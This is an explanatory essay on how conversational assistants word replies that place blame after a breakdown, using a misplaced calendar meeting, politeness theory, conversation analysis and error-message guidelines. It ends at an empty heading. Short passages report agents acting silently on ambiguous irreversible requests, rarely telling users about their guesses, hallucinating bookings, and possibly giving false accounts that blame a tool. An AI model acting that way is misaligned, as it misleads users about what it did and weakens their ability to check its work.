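# How conversational agents assign blame when communication breaks down

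## What does it mean for an assistant to assign blame?

A conversational agent is a program that people talk or write to in ordinary language. It may be a phone line that books rooms, a robot that chats, or an assistant that is built on a large language model and can also make changes in a calendar or mailbox. A communication breakdown occurs when the agent fails to hear, understand or act on what the user meant, or when the user fails to understand the agent. The turns in which the two sides deal with the breakdown are called repair. In its first turn after a breakdown, the agent can blame itself, the user, something outside the conversation, or no one.

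### One failed request

A user writes to an assistant, "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week." The calendar holds two such meetings, at 10 a.m. and at 3 p.m., and the user means the later one. The assistant moves the earlier one. The user notices and objects, and the assistant could now give any of these replies:

- **Self-blaming:** "Sorry, that was my mistake. I moved the wrong meeting." The user gets an admission of error and no hint of how the error came about.
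- **User-blaming:** "You didn't say which of your two Friday meetings with Sam you meant." This contains the most useful fact, that the request fitted two meetings. It leaves out that the assistant picked one without asking.
- **Third-party blame:** "The calendar service only returned one meeting with Sam." If true, this explains why no question came, and the user can expect the same trouble with any other repeated name. If false, the user now believes something wrong about a tool they probably can't inspect.
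- **Blame-free:** "You have two meetings with Sam on Friday, at 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Which one should move?" The user gets the fact and a way forward, but no account of the first attempt, and so no way to tell whether the assistant will guess again.

In *Who Is Responsible for a Dialogue Breakdown?*, Uchida, Minato and colleagues (2019) let a robot blame itself, the user or nobody when a conversation broke down. A fourth option is to blame a third party.

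An assistant can give the same information whether it blames itself or the user. For example, "Sorry, I should have asked: you have two meetings with Sam on Friday" blames the assistant but includes the same useful fact as a reply that blames the user. An experiment that compares a bare apology with a reply that names the missing detail therefore varies both blame and information, and either could cause any difference in what users do next. Wording complicates this further because a reply can imply fault without stating it.

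### Cause, responsibility and reproach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes purely causal blame, as when a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour, from the kind that one person directs at another and gives up when forgiving them. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* likewise separates causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it. After a breakdown, an assistant's reply can combine a claim about what caused the failure, a claim about who is responsible for it, and an act of reproach or apology.

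*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people get from cause to responsibility. Someone notices that an event broke a norm, looks for an agent who caused it, and judges whether the agent meant to cause it. If so, the agent's reasons determine how much blame follows. If not, it matters whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have.

Nobody meant to move the wrong meeting, so blame in the Friday case depends on what the user and the assistant should and could have done. The user could have written "3 p.m.", though it's less clear that someone who had forgotten the morning meeting should have. The assistant could have asked which meeting the user meant, if its search showed both. A helper with the calendar open also has a fairly clear duty to check it before moving meetings.

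Malle and colleagues distinguish privately judging that someone deserves blame from reproach, the public act of voicing that judgement. They argue that reproach needs warrant, meaning that the person blaming must be able to give grounds. A person can also judge that someone deserves blame without blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a conspirator who recognises that a partner's crime was wrong but admires how well the partner carried it out.

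In the Friday case, "your request fitted two meetings" is a claim about cause. "You should have told me which" assigns responsibility, and "please be more careful next time" is a reproach. The corresponding statements about the assistant itself are "I picked one without asking", "I should have asked" and "I apologise". A bare "sorry about that" commits the assistant to no view of cause or responsibility, since people would say the same about a picnic cancelled because of rain.

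Philosophers mostly treat interpersonal blame as a response to moral agents, and a calendar assistant is probably not one. Research on users doesn't have to settle this question, because it measures what people believe and do after they read "my mistake" from an assistant.

### An ambiguous request and an avoidable guess

The failure had two causes, and neither would have done harm alone. One was that the request was underspecified, meaning it left out information needed to carry it out as the user wanted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) traces underspecification to a request together with its context. The same request would have been complete in a week with only one Sam meeting.

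The other cause was the assistant's guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' reactions to underspecified queries into three types: asking for clarification, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of noticing the problem. The calendar assistant did the third.

Whether the assistant could have done better depends on what its search returned. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested requests of almost exactly this form, such as a request to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations are under that name. In each of 16 such tasks, they varied only the search result. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026. The action was irreversible, and the agents' instructions stated only their role.

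| What exists and what the search returns | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One matching record, shown | 80% of runs | 96–100% |
| Two records, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two records, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two records, both shown | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often acted on the record in view even when the result showed that there were two. Most of them could report that number when asked separately, so a silent guess is poor evidence that the agent missed the ambiguity. The newest models opened the second record every time and then refrained from acting.

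Even the newest models acted when the search showed only the first match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a lookup returns the same thing whether one record fits or two, any agent will act before its first question equally often in both situations. The cause then lies largely with whoever designed the search, and "the calendar service only returned one meeting" would be the accurate reply. Adding a note to the search result that other records might match brought the rate at which the newest models acted below 15%, but it did so even when only one record existed, so the models also held back on requests that had nothing wrong with them.

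Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on an unsettled assumption if it discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the act. A moved meeting, unlike a cancelled flight, can be moved back, so an agent could meet this standard by saying, "I moved your 10 a.m. with Sam; you also have one at 3 p.m." Agents seem to disclose such doubts less often than one would hope. In a test with reversible actions, 12 earlier agents acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs. The same paper cites a rule of agency law that an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. That rule makes the agent responsible only if it was in a position to see the conflict.

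### Grounding

Research on human conversation gives a reason to distrust the question "whose fault was it?" *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding as the joint process by which people establish that they have understood one another well enough for their current purposes. On this account, a contribution is complete only when the speaker has presented a sentence and the partner has accepted it by giving evidence of having understood.

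In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Although he has already said the words, he has not succeeded in asking her the question until that exchange is over. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states of a listener: not having noticed that anyone spoke, having noticed, having heard correctly, and having understood. The calendar assistant got all the words right but did not understand them.

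The assistant's first reply matters because it can give the user evidence of what the assistant understood. If it wrote only "Done", the user couldn't have spotted the error without opening the calendar. A reply such as "I've moved your 10 a.m. with Sam" would have exposed the misreading at once, just as reading a number back over the phone lets the other person catch a mistake.

Speakers also leave things out more or less on purpose. Clark and Brennan hold that people try to minimise the work they do together, and it often takes less joint work to offer a rough phrase and let the partner query it than to compose a perfect one. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied this for phrases that refer to a particular thing. The speaker offers a noun phrase, and speaker and partner then repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. The user who wrote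 "my Friday meeting with Sam" offered such a phrase and, as speakers ordinarily do, relied on the other side to object.

The user may still share some of the blame. Clark and Brennan observe that faults in email are harder to justify than faults in speech, because the writer had a chance to revise before sending. Someone typing a request to an assistant has that chance too. But the assistant can ask a question and get an answer in seconds, which email correspondents can't. On a grounding account, then, responsibility depends on who could have cleared up the misunderstanding most easily. That was the assistant in the case where it could see both meetings, but if its search had shown only one match, it may have been the user.

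Earlier chat assistants left much of this work to people. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label the turns in logs of conversations with OpenAI-based assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in a dataset where a human played the assistant. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns, a third as often as users did. But the humans who played assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, although on different tasks, so asking too few questions can't be the whole reason users had so much to correct.

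### Where the fault can lie

The Friday request is one of several kinds of breakdown, and the accurate reply depends on the kind. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) classified errors by the level at which user and system failed to match, using calls from 46 people to a system that booked conference rooms. Three rows of the table below use their examples, and the folder example comes from Zhao and colleagues.

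| Breakdown | Example | Where the fault mainly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "Thursday morning" comes through as "Friday morning" | The agent's speech recognition |
| Misreading a clear request | "Erase reservation" fails where "cancel reservation" works | The agent's language understanding |
| Underspecified request | "My Friday meeting with Sam", with two in the calendar | Between the request and the agent's guess |
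| False assumption by the user | "Delete the folder. It is empty", when it holds one file | The user's belief, if the agent had no way to check it |
| Task beyond the agent's ability | A room "for Monday or Tuesday", when the system cannot process "or" | Between the design and what the user expects of it |

The right-hand column is less precise than it looks. Even for mishearing, which caused most of the errors in their data, Bohus and Rudnicky found precise "blame assignment" hard. Noise and accent both played a part. The recogniser got 20.7% of words wrong for native speakers of English and 42.3% for non-native speakers. Those rates reflect the technology of 2005, but the difficulty remains, because "please speak more clearly" would blame a non-native speaker for a gap in the recogniser's models.

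A user's false assumption can either help an agent or mislead it. Zhao and colleagues took 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when a record was empty and gave them records with one item. The agents acted in 67% of runs when the user made no claim, but in 28% when the user wrongly said the record was empty, apparently because the statement gave them something to check. A false claim had the opposite effect when there were two matching records. Among 18 agents that acted reliably on a single record, the false claim "there is only one" raised acting from 65% to 78%.

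For tasks beyond the agent's ability, the name of a category can assign blame in advance. *ReIn* (2026) files both ambiguous and unsupported requests under "User's Erroneous Requests". It also notes that real users often fail to recognise an agent's hallucinations as they happen, and may rely on a booking that the agent never made. If the agent has misled a user about its abilities, an unsupported request is the user's error only in a limited sense.

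All of this assumes that somebody notices the breakdown. Bohus and Rudnicky separate non-understandings, where the system extracts no meaning, from misunderstandings, where it extracts a wrong one. Only non-understandings are immediately apparent, yet misunderstandings reduced task success about 2.2 times as much in their data. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a review of work from nine fields, likewise treats divergences that neither party recognises as the most consequential. The misunderstanding about the moved meeting went unrecognised until the user looked at the calendar.

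### What a reply can change

Once the user has noticed the problem, the assistant's reply can affect what they know. They might learn that they have two meetings with Sam on Friday, or that this assistant guesses when a description fits two things.

Assigning blame can also affect trust calibration, which is how closely the user's trust matches what the agent can do in each kind of case. A well-calibrated user would not check the agent's work when a request could refer to only one meeting, but would check it when the request could refer to two. Reliance, meaning what the user does based on what the agent says, may differ from the trust they report on a questionnaire.

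A third outcome is whether the user's next request is clearer, for example by including "my 3 p.m. with Sam". This differs from learning, since a user may understand what went wrong and still not bother to type the extra words.

Liking the agent is separate from all three and is easy to measure with a questionnaire. Bohus and Rudnicky made a related distinction, scoring whether callers completed each booking task separately from how satisfied they were on a seven-point scale. A gracious apology may make a user like the assistant without making them any less likely to send the same request next Friday. Someone who found "you didn't say which" rude may dislike the assistant from then on but include the time in every request.

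## How can a reply place blame without stating it?

A user who has just found that an agent moved the wrong meeting may take the question "Which Friday meeting?" to mean that they should have said which, even though it doesn't explicitly blame them. Two bodies of research help explain how people infer blame from such wording. Politeness theory is about how an utterance affects the standing of speaker and hearer. Conversation analysis uses detailed transcripts of recorded talk to study who fixes a misunderstanding and in which turn.

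### Face and threats to it

Brown and Levinson (1987) set out the best-known theory of politeness in *Politeness*, based on detailed study of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. Its central idea is face, the public self-image that people want to keep. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Brown and Levinson call anything that goes against either wish a face-threatening act.

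Such acts are very common. A teaching page, eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, gives the example of asking to borrow a pen, which threatens the other person's negative face by imposing on them. Apologising threatens the speaker's own positive face, because the speaker admits to having imposed and the other person may not accept the apology. EBSCO, a reference publisher, counts advice, along with orders and requests, as a threat to negative face, because each implies that the listener should change their plans.

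A correction threatens the user's positive face by pointing out their mistake. A clarification request threatens their negative face by making them stop and answer, and it can also threaten their positive face if it suggests that their request wasn't good enough. "Next time, give the time of the meeting" threatens both kinds of face. "That was my mistake" threatens the agent's face instead.

Brown and Levinson express the weight of a threat as a sum:

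W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act to be. "Which meeting did you mean?" is a small imposition whoever asks it, but it weighs more when a new clerk asks a judge than when one old colleague asks another. Because the three terms are added together, the hearer can't tell from very polite wording which of them was high. A user who reads "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but which meeting did you mean?" could conclude that the assistant is being deferential or that the question is more of a nuisance than it looked.

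The following list gives Brown and Levinson's strategies, with wording for the Friday case. A speaker should go further down the list as the threat gets heavier.

| Strategy | In the Friday case |
|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "Say which meeting." |
| Positive politeness: show approval or common ground | "Good idea to free up Friday. Which of the two shall we move?" |
| Negative politeness: play down the imposition | "Sorry to bother you, but could you tell me which one you meant?" |
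| Off record: give a hint that the speaker could deny | "There seem to be two meetings with Sam that day." |
| Silence | No question |

Implied blame mostly belongs in the off-record row. Suppose a request fails and the assistant replies, "Requests work best when they include a time." The reply mentions neither the user nor any failure, and the assistant could truthfully say it was only offering a tip. Even so, most users would understand that the request failed because they left out the time.

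Silence is a strange option for an assistant because it still has a request to handle. A person who decides not to ask for a pen goes without one, but an assistant that doesn't ask which meeting to move has to guess if it goes ahead. This saves the user a few seconds of typing, but the assistant may move the wrong meeting.

### Objections to the theory

Brown and Levinson present their model as universal, which critics dispute on several grounds. Some argue that the theory assumes rational individuals who guard their freedom of action, and that this describes Western people rather than everyone. Rong Chen defends the theory, arguing that neither rationality nor individualism is unique to Westerners. Chen also rejects the complaint that the model is too static for real interaction, and says that critics overlook how much its formula for weighing threats can explain.

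A more specific objection is to the order of the strategies, which ranks a hint as more polite than a direct statement. *On Apologising in Negative and Positive Politeness Cultures* compares English with Polish and Russian, whose speakers rely less on indirectness to be polite, and finds evidence against the link between indirectness and politeness. The order fits apologies particularly badly, because making an apology less direct doesn't make it more polite. "It seems a meeting may have moved unexpectedly" is very indirect and would be a poor apology in any of the three languages.

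The same book distinguishes disarming apologies from remedial ones. "Sorry, which meeting did you mean?" is disarming, since it softens something the speaker is about to do. "Sorry, I moved the wrong meeting" is remedial and mainly addresses the hearer's positive face. An assistant may say "sorry" in both cases, but only the remedial apology admits a fault.

In Brown and Levinson's scheme, a complaint threatens the hearer's positive face and an apology threatens the speaker's. Bergman and Kasper (1991) object that this doesn't explain how people usually carry out these acts, in particular whether they soften or strengthen them. People tend to soften requests ("could you possibly") and strengthen apologies ("I'm so sorry"), although both threaten somebody's face.

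These objections weaken the list of strategies more than the idea of face. *Brown and Levinson's face* (O'Driscoll, 2007) argues that positive and negative face are useful for a wider range of moves than the original model allows, which seems right for replies to a breakdown. Asking whose face each wording threatens, and which kind, is a useful way to compare two wordings. But the more indirect wording may not offend less, especially when an assistant serves users in dozens of languages.

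### Who gets to correct a turn

Politeness theory explains why a correction might sting, but evidence from recorded talk better explains why a plain question can feel like a correction. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied a large collection of taped conversations and found that people correct themselves vastly more often than others correct them. "Preference" here is a technical term for how turns are organised, and Schegloff and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't refer to the speakers' motives.

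The pattern arises partly because speakers get the first chances to fix a problem, during their own turn and just after it. Listeners seldom interrupt to fix it and instead wait until the turn is over. They often wait a moment longer, and speakers regularly use that moment to correct themselves.

When listeners do step in, they mostly just point to the problem and let the speaker correct it, even if they clearly know the answer. In one recording, someone remarks that it's about three o'clock. The other person asks what time it is, hears "three" again, and says, "I thought it was earlier." The first speaker then says, "Oh, two. Sorry." In another, a man calls a waitress a waiter, his companion repeats "Wait-er?", and he answers, "Waitress, sorry." Both speakers apologise, though nobody has accused them.

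A reply that leaves the correction to the speaker isn't always gentle. *Aggravated Correction* (1983) gives an example from a conversation about bikes, in which one person complains that a gear is hard to push. A listener repeats the word "gear" and demands to know what the speaker is talking about. The speaker then says, "I mean um brake." The preference for self-correction is therefore different from politeness, and an assistant could follow it and still be rude.

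Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they usually soften the correction, for example with a joke, a sign of uncertainty or the form "you mean X?". Schegloff and colleagues' explanation is that a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to respond, and normally does so. A correction replaces the expected response, so people often take it as disagreement.

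This applies directly to assistants. Suppose a user writes "erase my Friday meeting" and the assistant answers, "The correct term is 'cancel'." The answer shows that the assistant understood the request and could have cancelled the meeting, so the user will reasonably wonder why it corrected their wording instead.

Schegloff and colleagues mention one apparent exception, though they warn that it rests on passing observation and limited recorded data. Adults seem to correct children more freely, and the same may hold for anyone who isn't yet competent at something. An assistant that keeps correcting its users' phrasing therefore treats them as learners, which may suit a tutoring program but is odd when someone wants to move a meeting.

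Speakers have one more chance to repair their own words after the other person's response shows a misunderstanding. Schegloff explains in *Repair after Next Turn* that ordinary talk routinely shows how each person has understood the other, which lets people recognise a breakdown and repair it. An example in the 1977 paper is similar to the Friday case. Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and the other person starts pointing out shelters. Annie replies that she means the roads, not the shelters. She doesn't say that her question was vague or that the other person should have asked what she meant. "No, I meant the 3 p.m. one" likewise lets the assistant correct its action without settling whose fault the mistake was.

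### "What?" and "Sorry?"

Jeffrey Robinson argued in 2006 that a request for repair, in which a listener asks a speaker to repeat or explain something, tends to imply that the speaker is responsible for the trouble. "What?" leaves that implication in place, but "Sorry?" and "I'm sorry?" cancel it because the apology signals that the listener is responsible, perhaps for not having paid attention.

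The account would explain why "Sorry, I didn't catch that" became a natural phrase for machines that mishear. The machine takes the blame for mishearing while asking the user to repeat what they said.

James Murphy doubts that saying "sorry" always means accepting fault. For *Apologies made at the Leveson Inquiry*, Murphy collected 106 apologies that politicians made while giving evidence to a British public inquiry into the press in 2011 and 2012. Fifteen accompanied requests for clarification. In one, the politician Ed Miliband said "I'm sorry" and asked the inquiry's lawyer to explain what he was seeking from a question. The lawyer replied "Sorry!" and put the point again. Murphy thinks the lawyer took Miliband's "sorry" as a way to soften the request, and possibly as a complaint about the question, rather than as an admission of fault, and accepted the fault himself.

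The lawyer or the chairman apologised in return in three of the 15 cases, and nobody responded to the apology in the other 12. Nobody said anything like "not at all", which was the most common kind of response to politicians' other apologies. Apologies in return were much rarer elsewhere in the data, at four out of 90.

Three cases are not many, and they don't clearly count against Robinson. People who hear someone else accept blame often dispute it out of courtesy. When one witness apologised for answering the wrong question, the chairman said it was surely his own "poor question". The lawyer's "Sorry!" to Miliband may have been the same courtesy, in which case Miliband's apology did claim some fault. Miliband also asked for a particular kind of explanation, whereas Robinson's argument is about "Sorry?" on its own. Because Murphy searched for apologies, the data contain no "What?" requests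 for comparison.

Another exchange fits less well with the idea that an apology accepts responsibility. The lawyer had asked Vince Cable, then a minister, a question which assumed that he knew a certain lobbyist's name at the time. Cable answered "no I'm sorry!" and pointed out that he had already said otherwise. The lawyer apologised and agreed. Cable was plainly not admitting fault with his "sorry", which if anything introduced a correction. Murphy suggests that the word may have become so routine that it sometimes only marks something unexpected.

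An assistant's "sorry" is probably routine, so what follows it matters more than the word itself. "Sorry, I couldn't tell which meeting you meant" presents the problem as the assistant's limitation, while "Sorry, you'll have to be more specific" puts the fault on the user.

### Open requests, specific ones and guesses

Requests for clarification also differ in how much they show the user about what got through. Schegloff and colleagues rank them from weakest to strongest by how precisely they locate the trouble. "Huh?" and "What?" are the weakest, followed by single question words such as "Who?", a partial repeat with a question word ("All the what?"), a partial repeat alone ("One ten?"), and "You mean X?", which is the strongest.

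They give two pieces of evidence for this order. Speakers sometimes break off a weaker form halfway through and replace it with a stronger one, and when one attempt fails, the next tends to be stronger. In one conversation, a speaker says that a cousin "teaches there", and a man asks "Where?". The answer is Columbia. The man asks "Columbia?" and then "You mean Manhattan?", and this last question reveals that the speaker believes the university is in a place called Columbia.

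| Form | In the Friday case | What it shows | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "What?" or "Sorry?" | Something arrived, but not which part caused trouble | Repeat or rephrase everything |
| Specific | "Which Friday?" or "Which Friday meeting?" | Part of the request got through, and another part needs settling | Supply the missing detail |
| Guess | "Do you mean the 3 p.m. one?" | One complete interpretation | Accept or reject it |

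Open requests can lead a speaker to correct the wrong thing. In another of the recordings, a woman says that single beds are awfully thin to sleep on. A listener says "What?", and she starts again with "Single beds", which was not the problem. She changes "thin" only when someone else asks "You mean narrow?" A user who gets "Sorry, I didn't understand" from an assistant may likewise add the date when the trouble was the name, or speak more slowly when the system can't do the task. Because the reply doesn't identify the problem, they may also decide that they caused it.

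"Which Friday?" gives the user more information, but specific questions also carry assumptions. This one implies that the word "Friday" was unclear and doesn't indicate that there are two meetings. If the assistant already knows which Friday the user means, the question directs the user to a detail that needs no repair. "Which Friday meeting?" is better here because it suggests that there is more than one.

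A guess requires the least from the user and lets them reject the assistant's interpretation. If the guess is wrong, the mistake is the assistant's, so some of the risk of losing face shifts away from the user. But a guess can hide the alternatives. "Do you mean the 3 p.m. one?" leaves out the 10 a.m. meeting, and a user who has forgotten about it may say yes without realising there was a choice. A guess can also come across as a correction. If the user had written "my 4 p.m. with Sam", the same question would gently imply that they had the time wrong.

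A question that names both meetings avoids most of this. It takes a few more words than a guess, and it shows the user why the assistant has to ask.

### The four replies, phrase by phrase

The table lists what each phrase in the four replies to the Friday mistake presupposes, or takes for granted. A simple test is to reverse the claim and see which presuppositions remain. The reversed claim "You did say which of your two Friday meetings you meant" still presupposes that there are two.

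| Phrase | Grammatical subject | What it presupposes | Whose face it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, that was my mistake." | "that" | Something went wrong | The assistant's positive face |
| "I moved the wrong meeting." | "I" | Another meeting was the right one | The assistant's positive face |
| "You didn't say which of your two Friday meetings with Sam you meant." | "you" | There are two, and the user had one in mind | The user's positive face |
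| "The calendar service only returned one meeting with Sam." | "the calendar service" | It returned a meeting | Nobody's in the conversation, though perhaps its makers' |
| "You have two meetings with Sam on Friday, at 10 a.m. and 3 p.m." | "you" | Very little, since it states the facts outright | Nobody's, or barely |
| "Which one should move?" | "which one" | One of them should move | The user's negative face |

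The user-blaming reply is true and contains no word for fault, but "didn't" conveys blame. People rarely mention that someone didn't do something unless there was some reason to expect it. Nobody would write "you didn't say what Sam was wearing", for example. "You didn't say which" therefore implies that the user should have. "I didn't ask which of your two Friday meetings with Sam you meant" describes the same event just as truthfully and presupposes the same two meetings, but it attributes the omission to the assistant.

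The word "you" is a poor guide to whether a reply blames the user. "You have two meetings with Sam on Friday" describes the calendar and criticises nobody. A rule that assistants should avoid "you" after a failure would remove harmless sentences like this one, but would still allow "That request was too vague", which blames the user without mentioning them.

In the reply about the calendar service, the word "only" suggests fault. "The calendar service returned one meeting with Sam" just reports a result. Adding "only" suggests that there were more meetings to find and that the service missed them. This wording saves face for both the user and the assistant, which makes it tempting whether or not it's accurate.

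The blame-free reply is less neutral than its label suggests. "Which one should move?" would be an ordinary clarification request if the assistant asked it before acting. In the Friday case, the assistant asks it after moving the wrong meeting and after the user has objected. Asking at that point treats the user's original request as what needs repair and leaves out the assistant's guess. If Robinson is right about what requests for repair imply, the user may well infer that the problem was in their message, even though the reply contains no criticism. Adding "I moved the 10 a.m. one" would acknowledge what the assistant did without apologizing.

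The self-blaming reply faintly hints at the cause. "The wrong meeting" implies there was a right one, so a careful reader could work out that the request fitted more than one meeting, though most users probably won't.

### A speaker with no face of its own

Brown and Levinson's theory explains the choices of speakers who want approval and freedom, and who know their hearers want the same. A calendar assistant probably has no such wants. Its wording comes from its training and its developers' instructions, so the sum of distance, power and imposition can't explain why it phrased a question as it did.

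The formula doesn't work very well as advice to developers either. Users have almost total power over an assistant, since they can close it mid-sentence. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that the assistant should ask even small questions deferentially. That seems wrong for "10 a.m. or 3 p.m.?", which few people would find offensive from a program. Perhaps the hearer's power matters little when the speaker has nothing to lose.

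A person who says "my mistake" gives up some standing, though EBSCO notes that the benefits of such admissions often outweigh the loss. An assistant with no standing gives up nothing, so a user has less reason to take the phrase as a sign of regret. The company behind the assistant does have a reputation, which might suffer if its product keeps admitting errors. The user can still lose face, however. Like a curt printed sign, "You didn't say which" can embarrass or annoy them whether or not anyone is there to mean it.

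The findings of conversation analysis should carry over more easily, because they describe the order of turns and don't depend on what the speakers want. But typing to an assistant changes the opportunities for repair. The assistant can't see repairs that users make before sending a message. Its reply may then begin within a second, which removes most of the pause that human listeners leave for speakers to correct themselves. For example, a user who asks to move the meeting with Sam may then realise that there are two. With a human listener, they might have had time to add "the later one", but a fast assistant may move the meeting before they can.

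## Why are designers told not to blame the user, and whom do users blame?

Programmers had to decide whom to blame in error messages long before assistants could hold a conversation. Since the early 1980s, guideline writers have told them not to blame the user. These writers relied mostly on experience, and their early experiments changed other features of the messages along with the blame. They also tended to assume that users feel guilty when a computer fails, but a good deal of psychological research suggests that people are more likely to blame the computer than themselves.

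### A rule from the age of terminals

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, set out an early version of the rule against blaming users in a January 1981 workshop paper, which Badre (1991) reproduced in *A Workshop on the Gathering of Information for Problem Formulation*. Shneiderman reasoned that people make errors because they lack knowledge, have misunderstood something or have slipped, so they probably already feel confused and anxious. He argued that a message that condemns them makes them more anxious, which makes the error harder to fix and further errors more likely.

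Shneiderman's model was SCORPIO, the Library of Congress's catalogue search system. Its designers avoided the words "error" and "invalid". When one command failed, users read that SCORPIO "could not interpret" the fourth part of it, which was "supposed to be" a four-character option code. The correct format and an example followed. Shneiderman wrote that "blame is never assigned to the user", which is almost true. "Could not interpret" presents the failure as a limit of the system, but "supposed to be" still implies that the user broke a rule. The message also shows users which part of the command to change, which "INVALID" would not.

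Shneiderman also noted that a terminal that beeped at errors could embarrass its operator in front of colleagues. The compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) for MAD, an early programming language, printed a full-page picture of Alfred E. Neuman, the mascot of *Mad* magazine, whenever a program contained syntax errors. Novices enjoyed the joke at first, but stopped enjoying it once they had a drawer full of the pictures.

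In *Human Factors of Interactive Software*, Shneiderman described his efforts to educate the public about bad messages. He wanted people who saw "SYNTAX ERROR" to stop feeling guilty or inadequate and to get angry with the system's designer instead. He thought the fault lay with this third party, who had written a thoughtless message and would never see its effect.

In 1986 the rule became stricter. Smith and Mosier, in *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software*, told designers not to blame the user, not to personalise the computer and not to joke. They approved of "Entry must be a number" and rejected three alternatives:

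- "Illegal entry", because users may resent a computer that seems to lay down the law.
- "I need some digits", because a naive user may take the computer for a friendly colleague and expect human abilities from it.
- "Don't be dumber, use a number", because any joke wears thin when it keeps coming back.

An assistant that writes "Sorry, I misunderstood" would follow Smith and Mosier's advice on blame but not their advice on personality. They saw the computer as a tool with limits, which has nothing to apologise for. Even so, they drew on human manners when they recommended showing an error message two to four seconds after the entry, because people find immediate contradiction rude and a polite listener pauses before disagreeing. Such a pause also lets speakers correct themselves, but a delayed error message does this only if the user can still change the entry.

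Software companies have kept the rule. In *Message Box Text*, an older guide for Windows developers, Microsoft recommended "Cannot find filename" over "Filename error" and advised against using the word "error" at all. Google now teaches technical writers to replace "You specified a printer that's offline" with "The specified printer is offline." The new sentence gives the same cause without mentioning the user.

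These guides disagree about what should replace blaming the user. Google's course includes an exercise in which "Sorry, you are not allowed to leave feedback" counts as the wrong tone, so adding an apology isn't enough to fix a message. Its advice leads to replies that blame no one. The usability consultancy Userfocus recommends that the system take the blame, as a polite butler would, so that the user saves face. Both companies would say they were following the same rule.

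### Which reasons did anyone test?

The paper that Badre reproduced includes a pilot study, which Patrick Peck and David Fuselier ran under Shneiderman's direction in autumn 1979. They gave 22 students of COBOL, a business programming language, seven minutes to find and fix five bugs in a 132-line program. Eleven students saw the compiler's own messages, and the other eleven saw improved ones. The group with the improved messages scored an average of 8.5 out of 10, while the other group averaged 6.6, a statistically significant difference.

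The pilot didn't test blame, however. One of the compiler's original messages, "Word not a verb; scan skips to next verb", was confusing, but it contained no accusation. Its replacement, "Use AFTER PAGE instead of AFTER 1 PAGE", gave the correction. Peck and Fuselier's improved listing also left out code numbers and put blank lines around the messages. So the result is good evidence that people fix bugs faster when the error message includes the fix. Shneiderman called the study exploratory and his guidelines conjectures, and the headings for his studies of tone have no text under them.

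A few months later, *Human factors studies with system message styles* (Shneiderman, 1981) summarised five studies of messages from COBOL compilers and text editors. Shneiderman concluded that making messages more specific, more positive in tone and clearer can improve both correction rates and satisfaction, but his summary gave no separate result for tone. A message can also be positive and still blame the user, as in "Nearly there! You just forgot the time".

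| Reason for the rule | Who gave it | What supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning users makes them anxious, and anxiety causes more errors | Shneiderman's workshop paper | Experience, which he wanted experiments to check |
| "SYNTAX ERROR" makes people feel guilty or inadequate | Shneiderman | His impression of the public |
| Talk of "illegal" entries causes resentment | Smith and Mosier | An argument about how users would react |
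| Specific, clear and positive messages help people correct errors | Shneiderman | Five studies, with one joint conclusion about all three qualities |

Other writers made the claim about feelings more forcefully without adding much evidence. Shneiderman (1982), in *Designing computer system messages*, wrote that messages such as "FATAL ERROR, RUN ABORTED" shake novices and discourage them from continuing. The software designer Alan Cooper argued in *Ban the Bomb* that it is "humiliating and degrading" to hear from software that you have failed. He wanted to abolish error messages, chiefly by making errors impossible, for example by letting people select an option instead of typing it. A conversational agent can't make errors impossible, because people use it so that they can type what they like.

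In *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, an early paper about a text editor built at MIT, Michael Good observed that some design principles rest on experiments, while others have been repeated so often and with so little opposition that they are probably better than average. The rule against blaming users seems to have rested mostly on repetition.

Later work on programming hasn't settled the matter. In *On Novices' Interaction with Compiler Error Messages*, Prather, Pettit and colleagues noted that researchers who tested improved messages had reached conflicting conclusions. In 2019 Brett Becker and colleagues nevertheless included a positive tone among ten recommendations for such messages, along with context, examples and hints. It Will Never Work in Theory's 2021 summary of their work, *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful*, adds "Yes, this actually matters" to the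 item on tone, presumably because programmers tend to doubt it.

Designers still have reason to follow the rule. Writing "The specified printer is offline" takes almost no effort, and somebody who feels insulted by a machine has grounds to complain even if they don't make more errors afterwards. But a designer who removes blame from a message shouldn't expect the gains that Peck and Fuselier's students got from better information.

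### Apologies from computers

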